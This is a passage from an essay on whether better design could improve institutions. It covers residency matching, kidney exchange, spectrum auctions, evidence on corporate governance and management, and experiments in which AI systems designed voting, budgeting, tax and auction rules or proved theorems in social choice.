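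From 1952 a central clearing house collected ranked lists from students and hospitals and calculated the matches. Ten years later the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its posts, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, meaning no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Without stability, such pairs have a reason to make private deals, and participants abandon the clearing house.

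The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that the doctors' own procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. Its designers had found it without a theory, a decade before the theorists did. In the 1960s, British regions set up clearing houses of different designs, which came close to testing the survival argument. Of the eight that Roth compared, both stable ones lasted and four of the six unstable ones collapsed.

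The American system came under strain in the 1970s, when more doctors married other doctors and couples began to look for jobs outside it. No designer can fully solve the problem couples create, because sometimes every possible assignment gives some applicants and hospitals a reason to abandon it for each other. Suppose two hospitals, City and Lake, have one post each. Kim and Lee will come only as a couple, with Kim at City and Lee at Lake. Sam would take either post but prefers City. City prefers Kim to Sam, and Lake prefers Sam to Lee. If the couple gets the posts, Lake and Sam would rather have each other. If Sam goes to Lake, Kim won't come without Lee, so City's post stays empty and Sam would rather have it. If Sam goes to City, City would rather have Kim, and Lake would rather have Lee than nobody, so the couple displaces Sam and the cycle begins again.

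In 1995 the clearing house hired Roth to redesign its procedure. He and Elliott Peranson built a version, in use since 1998, in which students make the offers and couples are handled more systematically. It has found stable matches in practice, although one isn't guaranteed to exist. When Roth and Peranson ran it on earlier years' lists, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different job, so the old procedure, developed by trial and error, had already done almost as well for nearly everyone as the one designed with theory.

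A match can be stable without paying doctors fairly. Hospitals in the match set salaries in advance instead of bidding for particular doctors. In 2002 a group of doctors sued, alleging that this system held down their pay. Congress protected the match from such suits in 2004.

### Exchanging kidneys

Theory helped kidney patients much more. A patient may have a relative who is willing to give a kidney but has the wrong blood type. Until 2000, such a patient in the United States usually had to wait for a kidney from someone who had died. American law bans the sale of organs, so a market could not match patients with donors. But if one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, and another has type B and a type A donor, the patients can swap donors. A surgeon had suggested such swaps in 1986.

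In 2004 Roth and the economists Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to search a large pool of patients and donors for the best set of exchanges. Their first design allowed long cycles, and surgeons objected. Nobody can enforce a promise to give up a kidney, so a donor whose relative has already received one might back out. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side can't credibly promise to keep it. Surgeons get round it by performing all the operations in a cycle at once, so even a three-way exchange needs six operating teams.

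The economists therefore calculated how much of the gain would remain with only two-way and three-way exchanges, and found that most of it would. Another solution begins with a donor who wants nothing in return. That donor gives to the first patient, whose relative gives to the second patient, and so on. Nobody in the chain gives before their own relative has received, so if someone backs out, the next pair is disappointed but still has a kidney to exchange. In 2007 the surgeon Michael Rees started such a chain, which led to ten transplants.

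American hospitals went from a handful of kidney exchanges a year in the early 2000s to more than a thousand by the end of the 2010s, roughly one in six of the country's kidney transplants from living donors. But the waiting list still has around 90,000 people, because most patients have no willing donor. Hospitals also weakened the scheme, because they had an incentive to match their easiest patients internally and send only the hard cases to the national pools. Including the easy pairs in those pools would have made other exchanges possible. In 2019 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated that fixing this and related failures could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 percent.

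### Buying back the airwaves

For decades the US government gave away the right to use radio frequencies, first through hearings and then, in the 1980s, by lottery. A group of dentists won the licence to run a mobile phone service on Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase had recommended selling frequencies, but Congress didn't allow auctions until 1993.

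Auctions alone could not free frequencies that others already held. By the 2010s, mobile companies wanted channels that television stations were using, and clearing a usable block of spectrum required many stations to leave or move at once. If the government had negotiated with them one by one, each could have held out for a huge price.

The incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, whose designers included the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, bought and sold spectrum at the same time. The government offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered its offers. A station that refused kept the right to broadcast, possibly on a different channel. Before each reduction, a computer checked whether the station could still fit among those staying on air without interference. If it couldn't, its price stopped falling and the government bought it out. The best strategy for the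 owner of a single station was simply to accept as long as the price was higher than the station's value. The computer's task was much harder because it had to check nearly 3,000 stations against millions of possible conflicts, repeatedly. Milgrom, Segal and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown built the software the design depended on.

The auction moved 84 megahertz to new uses. Mobile companies paid about $19.3 billion, and 175 winning stations received about $10 billion. Moving the other stations cost the public up to $2.75 billion. Since nobody had to trade, these figures imply a gain of at least $6 billion, not counting whatever viewers lost.

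The government cleared less spectrum than it had hoped. It first tried to clear 126 megahertz, for which broadcasters wanted $86.4 billion and mobile companies offered $23.1 billion. It needed three more attempts before the offers covered what broadcasters wanted. Some investors had bought several stations in advance. An owner of several stations can keep one off the market to raise the price of the others, and Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues found evidence that this made the buyout more expensive.

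### Whether constitutions are like these markets

Competition worked best for the doctors' clearing houses, where the same people faced the same problem every year and could leave if the solution was bad. It did almost nothing for kidney patients or for the use of television channels, because the law gave nobody a way to profit from a better arrangement. Constitutions are more like the kidney and television cases, because few people can easily leave a country and nobody earns a profit by improving its constitution. So there may be a good deal of room to improve them.

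Whether a designer could find the improvement is much less clear. Surgeons and patients agree that more transplants are better, and the winning bids give a rough value for spectrum. But people who agree on all the facts about a constitution can still disagree about how much economic growth to give up for more equality, or how much power a majority should have over a minority.

Market designers could also test their procedures. Roth and Peranson could run a new procedure on old lists in an afternoon, and the kidney economists could try theirs on simulated patients. The designers still had to adapt to problems involving couples, surgeons and the owners of several stations. By contrast, a country learns how a new constitution works over several elections, while the economy, the parties and the voters also change. If the new rules work badly, the people who would have to fix them may be the ones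 who gained from them.

Some public institutions resemble these markets more than they resemble constitutions, because the people running them can state a goal, compare results and try again soon. Cities assign children to schools every year, governments constantly buy equipment and award contracts, and election officials can try a new ballot paper in one county before using it in the rest. The record of these redesigns gives more reason to expect gains from a better designer here than elsewhere.

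## How much the design and management of companies matter

Companies are easier to study than constitutions because there are millions of them, they report results every year, and many work under slightly different rules or run the same kind of factory in different ways. Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of a company's design and its management separately.

### What the standard corporation does

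Hansmann and Kraakman traced the spread of the standard corporation's five features. A railway funded by a thousand people investing £10,000 each shows why three of them matter. Legal personality lets the company itself own the track and sign contracts. Without it, a landowner might need a thousand signatures, and the creditors of one bankrupt investor could seize part of the line. Limited liability means no investor can lose more than their £10,000. Otherwise creditors would pursue the richest investors for the whole debt, and every investor would have to monitor the others' wealth. Transferable shares let an investor who needs cash sell to someone else while the railway keeps its capital.

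Companies use delegated management because a thousand owners can't decide on timetables together. The owners elect a board, which appoints managers and can dismiss them. The remaining feature, investor ownership, gives the profits and the right to elect the board to the people who supplied the capital. Investors mostly want the same thing, a good return, so they agree more easily than drivers, engineers and passengers would. They also serve as the outsider that Holmstrom's team of partners needed.

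These arrangements leave managers in charge of other people's money. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) compares the corporation to a republic, in which shareholders are the voters, directors are their representatives and managers are the bureaucrats. Much of the debate about company design is over how to divide power among these groups, and whether workers should have a vote too.

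### The case that companies are already well run

The best argument that more intelligence would add little to companies is that they may already choose the practices that suit them. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2010) describes this view in order to test it. An Indian factory, for example, might have no quality control system because wages are so low that repairing defects is cheap. Its methods would look backward to a visitor from Japan but would be right for India. Management scholars call this the contingency view. The rival view is that some practices are better almost everywhere.

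NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, a summary of the same research, says economists have typically believed that competition drives badly managed companies out of business.

If this argument is right and companies already choose well, free expert advice should hardly change their results. The same reasoning applies to design, since founders who write a bad charter should get less for their shares.

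### The rights of shareholders

In the 1980s many large American companies adopted defences against hostile takeovers. Some staggered their directors' terms so that a buyer could not replace the whole board at once. Others promised departing managers large payments or limited shareholders' ability to call meetings. Gompers and colleagues tracked 24 such rules at about 1,500 companies and gave each company a point for every rule that weakened its shareholders' power. They labelled companies with five points or fewer "democracies" and those with 14 or more "dictatorships". The democracies' shares returned 8.5 percentage points a year more than the dictatorships' from September 1990 to December 1999, after adjustment for standard risk factors.

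That would be a huge effect for a few clauses in a charter, and Gompers and colleagues made no strong claim about its cause. Other observable differences between the companies could explain up to a third of it. *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, found that the gap had disappeared in the period from 2000 to 2008.

The rules could still have mattered, because unusual returns come from surprises. Suppose a well-governed company earns £10 a share every year, a badly governed one earns £8, and investors want a return of 10 percent. Once investors know the difference, they will pay £100 for the first share and £80 for the second, and both will return 10 percent. The second share does worse only while people overpay for it. Bebchuk and colleagues found signs that investors had learned the difference. Until about 2001, the profits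 of well-governed companies were more likely to beat analysts' forecasts, but afterwards they were not. Companies with weak shareholder rights still had lower market values relative to their assets, and poorer operating results.

The link between these rules and performance has therefore lasted, but it's still unclear how much of it the rules cause. If Bebchuk and colleagues are right about learning, investors in one of the world's most closely watched markets took about a decade to price in rules that anybody could look up. That would be evidence against the idea that competition works quickly.

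### Workers on the board

A 1994 reform in Germany provides a cleaner test. A German stock corporation has a supervisory board, which appoints the executives and approves major decisions. Before the reform, nearly all of these corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats. The reform dropped this requirement for corporations formed after 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies formed in the two years before the cut-off with those formed in the two years after.

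Evidence from Germany contradicts a prediction that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling made in 1979. They expected workers with a say in running a company to start "eating it up" by turning its assets into income for themselves, and investors to stop supplying capital. German companies with worker directors paid between 0.4 and 2.3 percent more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the main estimates rule out a difference above about 4 percent. Value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher, and profitability was not measurably different.

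The effect on investment is less certain, though worker directors did not drive investors away. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reported that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) now describe these companies' capital intensity as slightly higher, if anything.

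Results from other countries are similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. Large French companies had to add worker directors in 2015, and the effects were also small, even though French labour relations are much more hostile. Across 14 European countries, Jäger and Schoefer report no significant effect of such reforms on wage growth, productivity growth or GDP per person, though national comparisons are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

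Jäger and Schoefer suspect the effects are small partly because the laws give workers so little power. Shareholders can almost always outvote the workers, and many European companies already consult their staff informally. The German experiment therefore tested a small change to the investor-owned company, and a board with a worker majority might behave very differently.

Employee ownership is a bigger change, because the workers choose the board and share the profits. The Mondragon cooperatives in Spain employ tens of thousands of people, so it can work on a large scale. But workers who put their savings into their own employer are probably unlike the average workforce, so comparing their company's profits with a conventional rival's won't isolate the effect of ownership. A fair test would need something like Germany's cut-off date, which applied the rule based on when a company was formed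 instead of what its owners preferred.

### Consultants in Indian textile plants

The best evidence on management comes from the experiment in India that Bloom and colleagues ran to test the contingency view. The consultancy Accenture offered free help to 66 textile companies near Mumbai, and 17 accepted. The companies made cotton cloth, and most lacked basic procedures for quality and stock control that comparable factories in Europe, the United States and Japan had used for decades. Every plant in the experiment got a month of diagnosis, and plants chosen at random also got four months of help carrying out the recommendations.

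In the 2013 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues found that the new practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year and led the companies to open more plants within three years. PEDL (2017), a research programme on businesses in poor countries, estimates that the consulting cost about $250,000 per company and raised profit by $325,000 in the first year, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months. The companies kept the same legal form and the same family owners.

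These practices appeared very profitable, but the owners weren't already using them, mainly because they didn't know about them. Some directors did know, but put off the changes or argued with their relatives about whether the changes would be profitable.

Competition had not removed the weaker companies because the better ones found it hard to expand. Owners feared that managers from outside the family would steal, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices in return for kickbacks. So in practice, every plant needed a trusted male relative to run it. The number of men in the family predicted a company's size far better than anything else. The best-managed company had only one plant, because its founder had no brothers or sons.

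The experiment poses a problem for premise 3 as well as premise 2. The knowledge the owners lacked was mostly general, so outsiders could bring it with them, although the consultants then spent months fitting it to each plant. But the owners didn't need a reasoner better than any human expert, since the practices had been standard elsewhere for decades.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues went back to the companies nine years later for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received the full treatment had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time, but they were still well ahead of the plants that had received only the diagnosis. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same company. Alchian thought copying would spread good methods through an industry, but few practices had spread between these companies.

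The trial covered only seventeen companies, each with hundreds of employees, so it can't show that a multinational with hundreds of thousands could make similar gains.

### Management around the world

Surveys suggest that weak management is common elsewhere too. The World Management Survey has covered more than 35 countries in over 20,000 interviews, according to LSE's *Improving productivity through better management practices*. Interviewers ask how a company monitors its work, sets targets and decides on promotions, then score the answers from 1 to 5. In early results, medium-sized American manufacturers averaged 3.33 and Indian ones 2.65. The researchers attribute a quarter to a third of the productivity gaps between and within countries to management.

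Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, ask whether good management practices are like a technology, which makes almost any company more productive, or are styles that suit only some companies. On the second, "contingency" view, these scores would merely reflect local conditions. The most direct evidence comes from *The International Empirics of Management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, 2024), which used surveys from 14 countries. In every country, companies that tracked their performance, set clear targets and promoted people on merit tended to be more productive and more profitable. If companies were only picking the style that suited them, it would be odd for the same practices to go with success in Denmark, Pakistan and Uruguay.

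These are correlations, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on management. A perfect score also isn't necessarily best for every company, since monitoring takes time and a small workshop may not need formal targets. Still, strong competition probably doesn't remove most of the waste. Scur and colleagues found wide differences in management practices even in the United States, where competition is strong. In some American industries whose products hardly vary, such as cement, ice and white bread, a plant near the top of the range is about twice as productive as one near the bottom.

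### Capital and workers in the wrong companies

A country can also lose output because its capital and workers are in the wrong companies, which economists call misallocation. If one more worker would add £10,000 a year to output at one company and £30,000 at another, moving a worker from the first to the second would raise output by £20,000 a year. In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that India could raise its manufacturing output by 40 to 60 percent if it allocated capital and labour as efficiently as the United States did, and by 100 percent if it allocated them perfectly.

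Those figures depend on strong assumptions. Researchers can't observe what one more worker would add at every plant, so they usually infer it from the plant's average revenue per unit of input, and errors in the accounts can look like misallocation. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, found a way to detect some of these errors. If a plant earns 100 but records 120, and its true revenue grows by 10 percent, to 110, the accounts show a rise from 120 to 130, or only 8.3 percent. A plant that looks unusually productive but whose recorded revenue rises relatively little when its inputs grow therefore probably has overstated revenue or understated inputs.

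Correcting for this lowered the estimated potential gains by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States. In the uncorrected data, American manufacturers appeared to be producing only a third of what they could by 2013, which would have made the United States less efficient than India. The corrected figure is above two thirds.

*Misallocation in Firm Production* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) measures misallocation without most of the usual assumptions. Ecuador awards some public construction contracts by lottery, so the paper could compare what happened to sales and costs when companies won or lost by chance. The data cover about 9,000 companies. An extra dollar of inputs produced about $1.13 of output on average, and this figure varied little between companies. In a perfect allocation, it would be exactly $1 at every company. The estimated loss from misallocation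 is only 1.6 percent relative to a perfect allocation. The same data would have implied a loss of 66 percent under the common assumption that doubling a company's inputs always doubles its output.

Builders in Ecuador may be unusual. In work described on a World Bank blog, David Hughes and a co-author studied an experiment that gave grants to very small businesses in Sri Lanka. They estimated that moving capital to where it was most productive would raise the businesses' output by 22 percent. Better design couldn't achieve all of that gain, because some of the differences between companies that economists read as misallocation would remain in an efficient allocation, as Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen (2026) point out in *Wedges*.

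On this evidence, the largest estimates of misallocation look unreliable, and a planner who only moved capital and workers between companies might gain much less than they suggest. But the Ecuadorian study provides little evidence about management, because Carrillo and colleagues assume that each company already produces as much from its inputs as its technology allows, which was not true of the Indian plants.

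### Legal form and everyday practice

Comparing these results understates how much a company's legal form matters relative to its practices. Worker directors were associated with 2 to 8 percent more value added per worker in Germany, whereas consultants raised productivity by 17 percent in India. But the German reform affected a minority of seats in companies that investors still controlled, while the consultants worked in plants that lacked basic procedures. Nobody has tested the effect of taking limited liability or legal personality away from randomly chosen companies, but it would probably be enormous. The small effects come from amending a design that already works, so we can't use them to predict how a radically different one would perform.

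Companies can also be badly run because of how other institutions are designed. If Indian owners had been able to trust outside managers, or to recover what dishonest ones stole, the best-run companies could have built more plants and taken customers from the rest. A better way of enforcing contracts might therefore have improved management across the industry without anyone advising the companies.

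The sceptical claim is therefore more plausible for the legal form of companies than for their management. Modest changes to who sits on the board of a large company in a rich country seem to make little difference. But the companies in the Indian trial were not already managing themselves about as well as they could, and it seems doubtful that even companies in the United States are.

### Advice from an AI system

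If many owners don't know about profitable practices, a cheap AI adviser ought to be worth a lot to them. Few small companies could afford $250,000 for consultants, and even a later programme in Colombia that used local consultants cost about $30,000 per company.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The assistant ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The others received a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

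Results may have improved by about 15 percent for owners whose businesses were in the top half before the trial, but they fell by nearly 10 percent for those in the bottom half. If the halves count equally, the average gain is only 2.5 percent, which would be easy to miss. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two groups than for the gain in the top half.

According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The article attributes the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading suggestions that they lacked the judgement to reject. For example, an AI assistant might tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices and advertise more. An owner who knows that the shop barely makes money on each sale would not cut prices, but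 another owner might do so and lose more money.

This is discouraging because the Indian trial found large gains at badly managed companies, and in Kenya the weaker businesses were the ones that lost. A newer model would probably give less generic advice, especially if it prompted owners for their costs before suggesting a price, and it might also flag risky ideas. But the consultants in India also inspected the plants for a month and stayed for four more to help make the changes, and senior managers had to set aside a day a week to work with them.

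An AI system would come closer to what the consultants did if it could read a company's accounts and stock records and check every week whether anyone had acted on its advice. It might also keep good practices going after a manager left, since such departures were one of the main reasons the Indian plants gave those practices up, though the directors would still have to find time to use it.

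## What happened when AI designed the rules

The shopkeepers in Kenya got advice from an AI assistant, but the rules they traded under stayed the same. Other researchers have let AI systems write the rules and compared them with rules that people designed. These experiments are the most direct test of the sceptical claim, although the institutions in them are far smaller than a parliament or a company.

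### Sharing a common fund

The first landmark study came from the AI company DeepMind. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system design a rule for dividing money among people in an online game. In each round, one player in a group of four received ten coins and the other three received identical amounts of between two and ten. Each player privately put some coins into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60 percent, and a rule divided it among the four.

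Equal division gives people a reason to free-ride. Suppose all four players have ten coins. If they all contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 to 64 and each gets 16. But a player who keeps their ten coins while the others contribute everything ends up with 22, because the fund grows from 30 to 48 and pays everyone 12. Under this rule, contributions fell over the ten rounds.

Koster and colleagues took two other rules from political philosophy. The "libertarian" rule returns 1.6 coins for every coin a player puts in, which ends free-riding but leaves poor players poor. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed. If one player has ten coins, the other three have two each, and all contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 to 25.6 and each player gets 6.4. The rich player would have done better to keep the ten coins,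 and in the experiment rich players contributed less when the others were poorer.

Training an AI system on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the team collected about 4,000 sets of pilot data and trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI designer tried out rules on these virtual players and gradually adjusted them to win more votes. The team then tested the result on real people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

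The rule that came out of this was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Real players tried it and a rival for ten rounds each and then voted:

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
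| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

Players probably voted for the rule they preferred. A group's chance of continuing to play under a rule equalled that rule's share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

The win over the human referees is less impressive than it looks. The referees were 61 former players with about an hour of training, who earned £2 for each vote they won. The liberal egalitarian rule was a much harder test, since it had beaten a family of similar rules in a tournament among the virtual players. The AI beat that rule by nine points overall but won only 47.4 percent of the vote in the most unequal games, a statistical tie. A sceptic can fairly say that philosophers had already come close to the best rule for this game.

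The AI rule trained on self-interested players shows how a capable designer can go wrong. It gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who made up a majority. But when real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group, including the poorer players, ended up with less. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two AI rules did equally well. The better design therefore depended on data about how people respond to inequality. Researchers can easily collect such data for a ten-round game, but not for a constitution that no country has lived under.

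Koster and colleagues also warn that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they deny that their results support government by AI.

### Taxes and auctions

Researchers at the software company Salesforce had tried something similar with income tax in 2020. In their simulation, the AI Economist, artificial workers gather materials, trade them and build houses, while an AI planner sets the tax rates. The planner's tax schedule scored 16 percent higher on a measure combining equality and productivity than a schedule based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people recruited online played a version of the simulation, the two schedules scored about the same on that measure, but the AI's did better on another measure that gave more weight to the poor.

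Auctions suit an AI designer better because the seller only wants revenue, but the best auction can still be hard to find. Suppose a seller has two paintings and one possible buyer, who values each painting independently at anything from £0 to £100. Offering them separately at £50 each brings in £50 on average. The best menu offers either painting for about £67 or both for about £86, and brings in about £55. Nobody has a general formula for the best rules when there are several bidders and several objects.

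Neural networks can search for auction designs. One part of the network allocates the items, another sets what each bidder pays, and training adjusts both to raise revenue. The difficulty is giving bidders no reason to lie. A system called GemNet produces only auctions in which bidders cannot gain by lying, whereas an earlier one, RegretNet, merely penalises designs in which they could.

*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) calculates a ceiling on what any auction with fully honest bidding could earn. The ceiling is within 1.8 percent of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two objects, and within 3.7 percent for three bidders and two objects. So even a superhuman designer could raise revenue very little further in these small auctions. Finding the designs and proving how good they were both required AI methods.

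RegretNet's reported revenue sometimes exceeded this ceiling, which means its bidders could have profited by lying. An and Du explain that during training, a program searches for each bidder's most profitable lie. If the search misses it, the auction wrongly appears to give bidders no reason to lie. Bidders with better AI advisers would be more likely to find the lie.

### Learned voting rules

Researchers have also trained neural networks to pick a winner from a set of ballots. Some networks learn to copy a known rule, and others learn to pick whichever candidate makes the voters best off. An and Du's survey describes networks of the second kind that beat classical rules on the welfare measure they were trained for.

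But a network can copy a voting rule's results without following its principles. Under the Borda count, moving a candidate up a ballot can never make that candidate lose. A network might pick the Borda winner in nearly every ordinary election and still break this principle on unusual ballots, because training rarely includes the cases where the principle matters. Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou found such gaps when they tested networks on unfamiliar ballots. Training a network directly on the principles worked better, and it produced rules quite different from any that already had a name.

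Strategic voting is another difficulty. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, trained two networks against each other. One picked the winner from voters' scores for the candidates. The other learned which false scores would get each strategic voter a better result. About a fifth of the voters were strategic. When they knew only people's preferences, the rule trained against them preserved much more welfare than one trained on honest ballots.

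But when voters knew who would win if everyone voted honestly, they could still exploit the rule to some extent. Real voters learn roughly the same thing from opinion polls, and theorems like Gibbard's show that a complete solution is impossible. Li and colleagues used simulated voters, film ratings, and ballots from an experiment held during the 2017 French presidential election, so no live voter has yet tried to exploit such a rule.

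### Budgets decided by residents

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside some money, residents vote on projects such as parks and clinics, and a rule turns the votes into a list of projects to fund. The most common rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with nothing.

In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) had a language model look for better rules. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do. The model first wrote a set of rules, each with a short description and code that scores every project. A program ran the rules on past elections and graded them. The model then combined or modified some of the better rules, and the best of the old and new ones went into the next round.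 When progress stalled, the model wrote itself new instructions.

A rule's grade was the benefit it brought voters, as a share of the highest possible total, minus a large penalty if it was too unfair. Suppose a fifth of the voters want the same cycle paths, which would cost a fifth of the budget. The group can claim that each member should get at least as much benefit from the final list as from the paths. The fairness score is 1 if the list satisfies every such claim, and lower the further it falls short.

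The data came from 617 real elections in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The model developed its rules for approval ballots on 74 small American elections, and the team then tested them on others. These are the results for 225 elections with at least 1,000 voters, counting the money spent on projects that each voter approved:

| Rule | Benefit to voters | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
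| Most approvals first | 97.1% | 0.69 |
| Equal shares, leftover money to the most approved projects | 79.7% | 0.93 |
| Language model's rule | 81.4% | 0.90 |
| Equal shares, leftover money by the language model's rule | 77.4% | 0.94 |

"Equal shares" gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve. The second row shows roughly the highest total benefit that existing fair rules achieved. In the large elections, the language model's rule added roughly two percentage points but was slightly less fair. In the smaller test elections, it gained about two points with no loss of fairness. If benefit means the number of approved projects that get funded, the gain in the large elections shrinks to a tenth of a point.

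One of the rules the model found is easy to write down:

score = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget).

If 64 percent of voters approve a swimming pool that would take 60 percent of the budget, it scores 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. A playground with 36 percent approval that would take 10 percent scores 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so the city funds the playground first.

This is a small but real improvement on rules that specialists had worked on for years. But the team tested the new rule on old ballots, so nobody could respond to it. Because the formula favours cheap projects, campaigners could learn to split a large project into several small ones.

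### Theorems

Electing a committee raises the same question of fairness to groups, and in 2026 an AI system settled the main open problem about it. Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of ten by approving as many candidates as they like. Ten voters are entitled to one seat, and 30 voters to three. Those 30 voters have a fair complaint if there are three candidates they would all rather have than the whole elected committee, because each voter approves more of the three than of the committee's members. In 2017 researchers asked whether there is always a committee that leaves no group with such a complaint. Every known voting rule sometimes failed to produce one.

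*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) presents a rule that always succeeds. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the rule and the proof.

In the proof, every voter has one unit of imaginary money. Voters pay for winners they approve and keep the rest as a reserve, which is at least as large as their biggest payment. No winner collects more than ten units, and the supporters of any losing candidate have less than ten units in reserve between them. Suppose 30 voters all prefer a list of three candidates to the committee. Each offers their old payment to anyone on the list who is already a winner, and their whole reserve to each losing candidate on it they approve. Since each of the 30 approves more candidates on the list than on the committee, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, each voter's offers come to at least one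 unit. The total is therefore at least 30. But no candidate on the list can attract more than ten units, and the losing candidates attract less, so the total must be below 30. This is a contradiction, so no such group can exist.

Suitable payments always exist. The new rule selects the committee and payments that spread each voter's money as evenly as possible. If a losing candidate's supporters held ten units or more in reserve, replacing some winner with that candidate would make the spread more even. So with the best committee, no losing candidate's supporters hold that much in reserve.

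Becker and colleagues set out to find committees that came close to satisfying every group. GPT-6 Astra first improved the approximation and then, after repeated prompting, found the exact solution. The researchers suggested aiming for a stronger version of the property and rewrote the proof so people could follow it. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem.

This is strong evidence that specialists can miss a better design. Nobody had known whether any rule could satisfy every group, so better reasoning ruled out a possible limit. The practical effect is more modest, because researchers already knew a rule that could do this for committees of up to eight members, and most parliaments don't use approval ballots. The theorem also takes the ballots as given, so it doesn't protect against people who misstate what they want.

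AI has contributed to other theorems in this field. GPT-6 Pro did much of the technical work on one theorem in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra wrote the first proof of another in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026). For *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), researchers found a proof through repeated exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol.

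*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini extended a version of the revelation principle for auctions in which advertisers' language models bid to influence a text they write together. The original proof covered only bids that are fractions of whole numbers, while Gemini's covers every number, including the square root of two. The theorem is new but changes nothing in practice, because people bid in pounds and pence. Gemini also corrected a sign error in the original payment formula, which as printed would never have charged a bidder anything. That correction is probably more useful to anyone who wants to run such an auction.

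### Groups that write their own text

DeepMind has also tested whether AI can help people agree on wording, which is a large part of politics. Its Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a joint statement on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. After members write down their opinions, a language model drafts several statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the statement and the system revises it.

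British participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. But the mediators were other participants picked at random, so a professional might have done better. Participants also never spoke to one another, so the experiment didn't test the kind of open argument Habermas had in mind. And agreeing on a statement doesn't settle who will pay for the policy. The machine looks more like a better way to run a citizens' assembly than a new design for one.

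AI agents did much worse when nobody gave them a procedure. In the Free Systems essay on political superintelligence, Andrew Hall describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, while they got almost nothing of substance done. Hall thinks the problem can be solved but concludes that someone has to design good government for AI agents, because it won't emerge by itself.

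This is one experiment, which Hall describes in a few sentences, so it can't show how AI agents behave in general. But Hall's agents, like the people who write a real constitution, had no shared measure of success. In the successful experiments, DeepMind's designer was trained to win votes, and GPT-4o mini was graded on every rule it wrote.

### Rules that people can follow

An AI system might find a rule that scores better but that few people understand. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and colleagues raised this trade-off between performance and simplicity in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). It matters most in elections, because the losers have to accept the result. Anyone can recount a plurality election by sorting ballots into piles, but even the smaller network that Li and colleagues trained has about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A candidate who lost under that network could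 rerun it but couldn't explain to supporters why the other side won.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the truthful mechanism that the revelation principle guarantees may be complicated, slow or impossible to compute.

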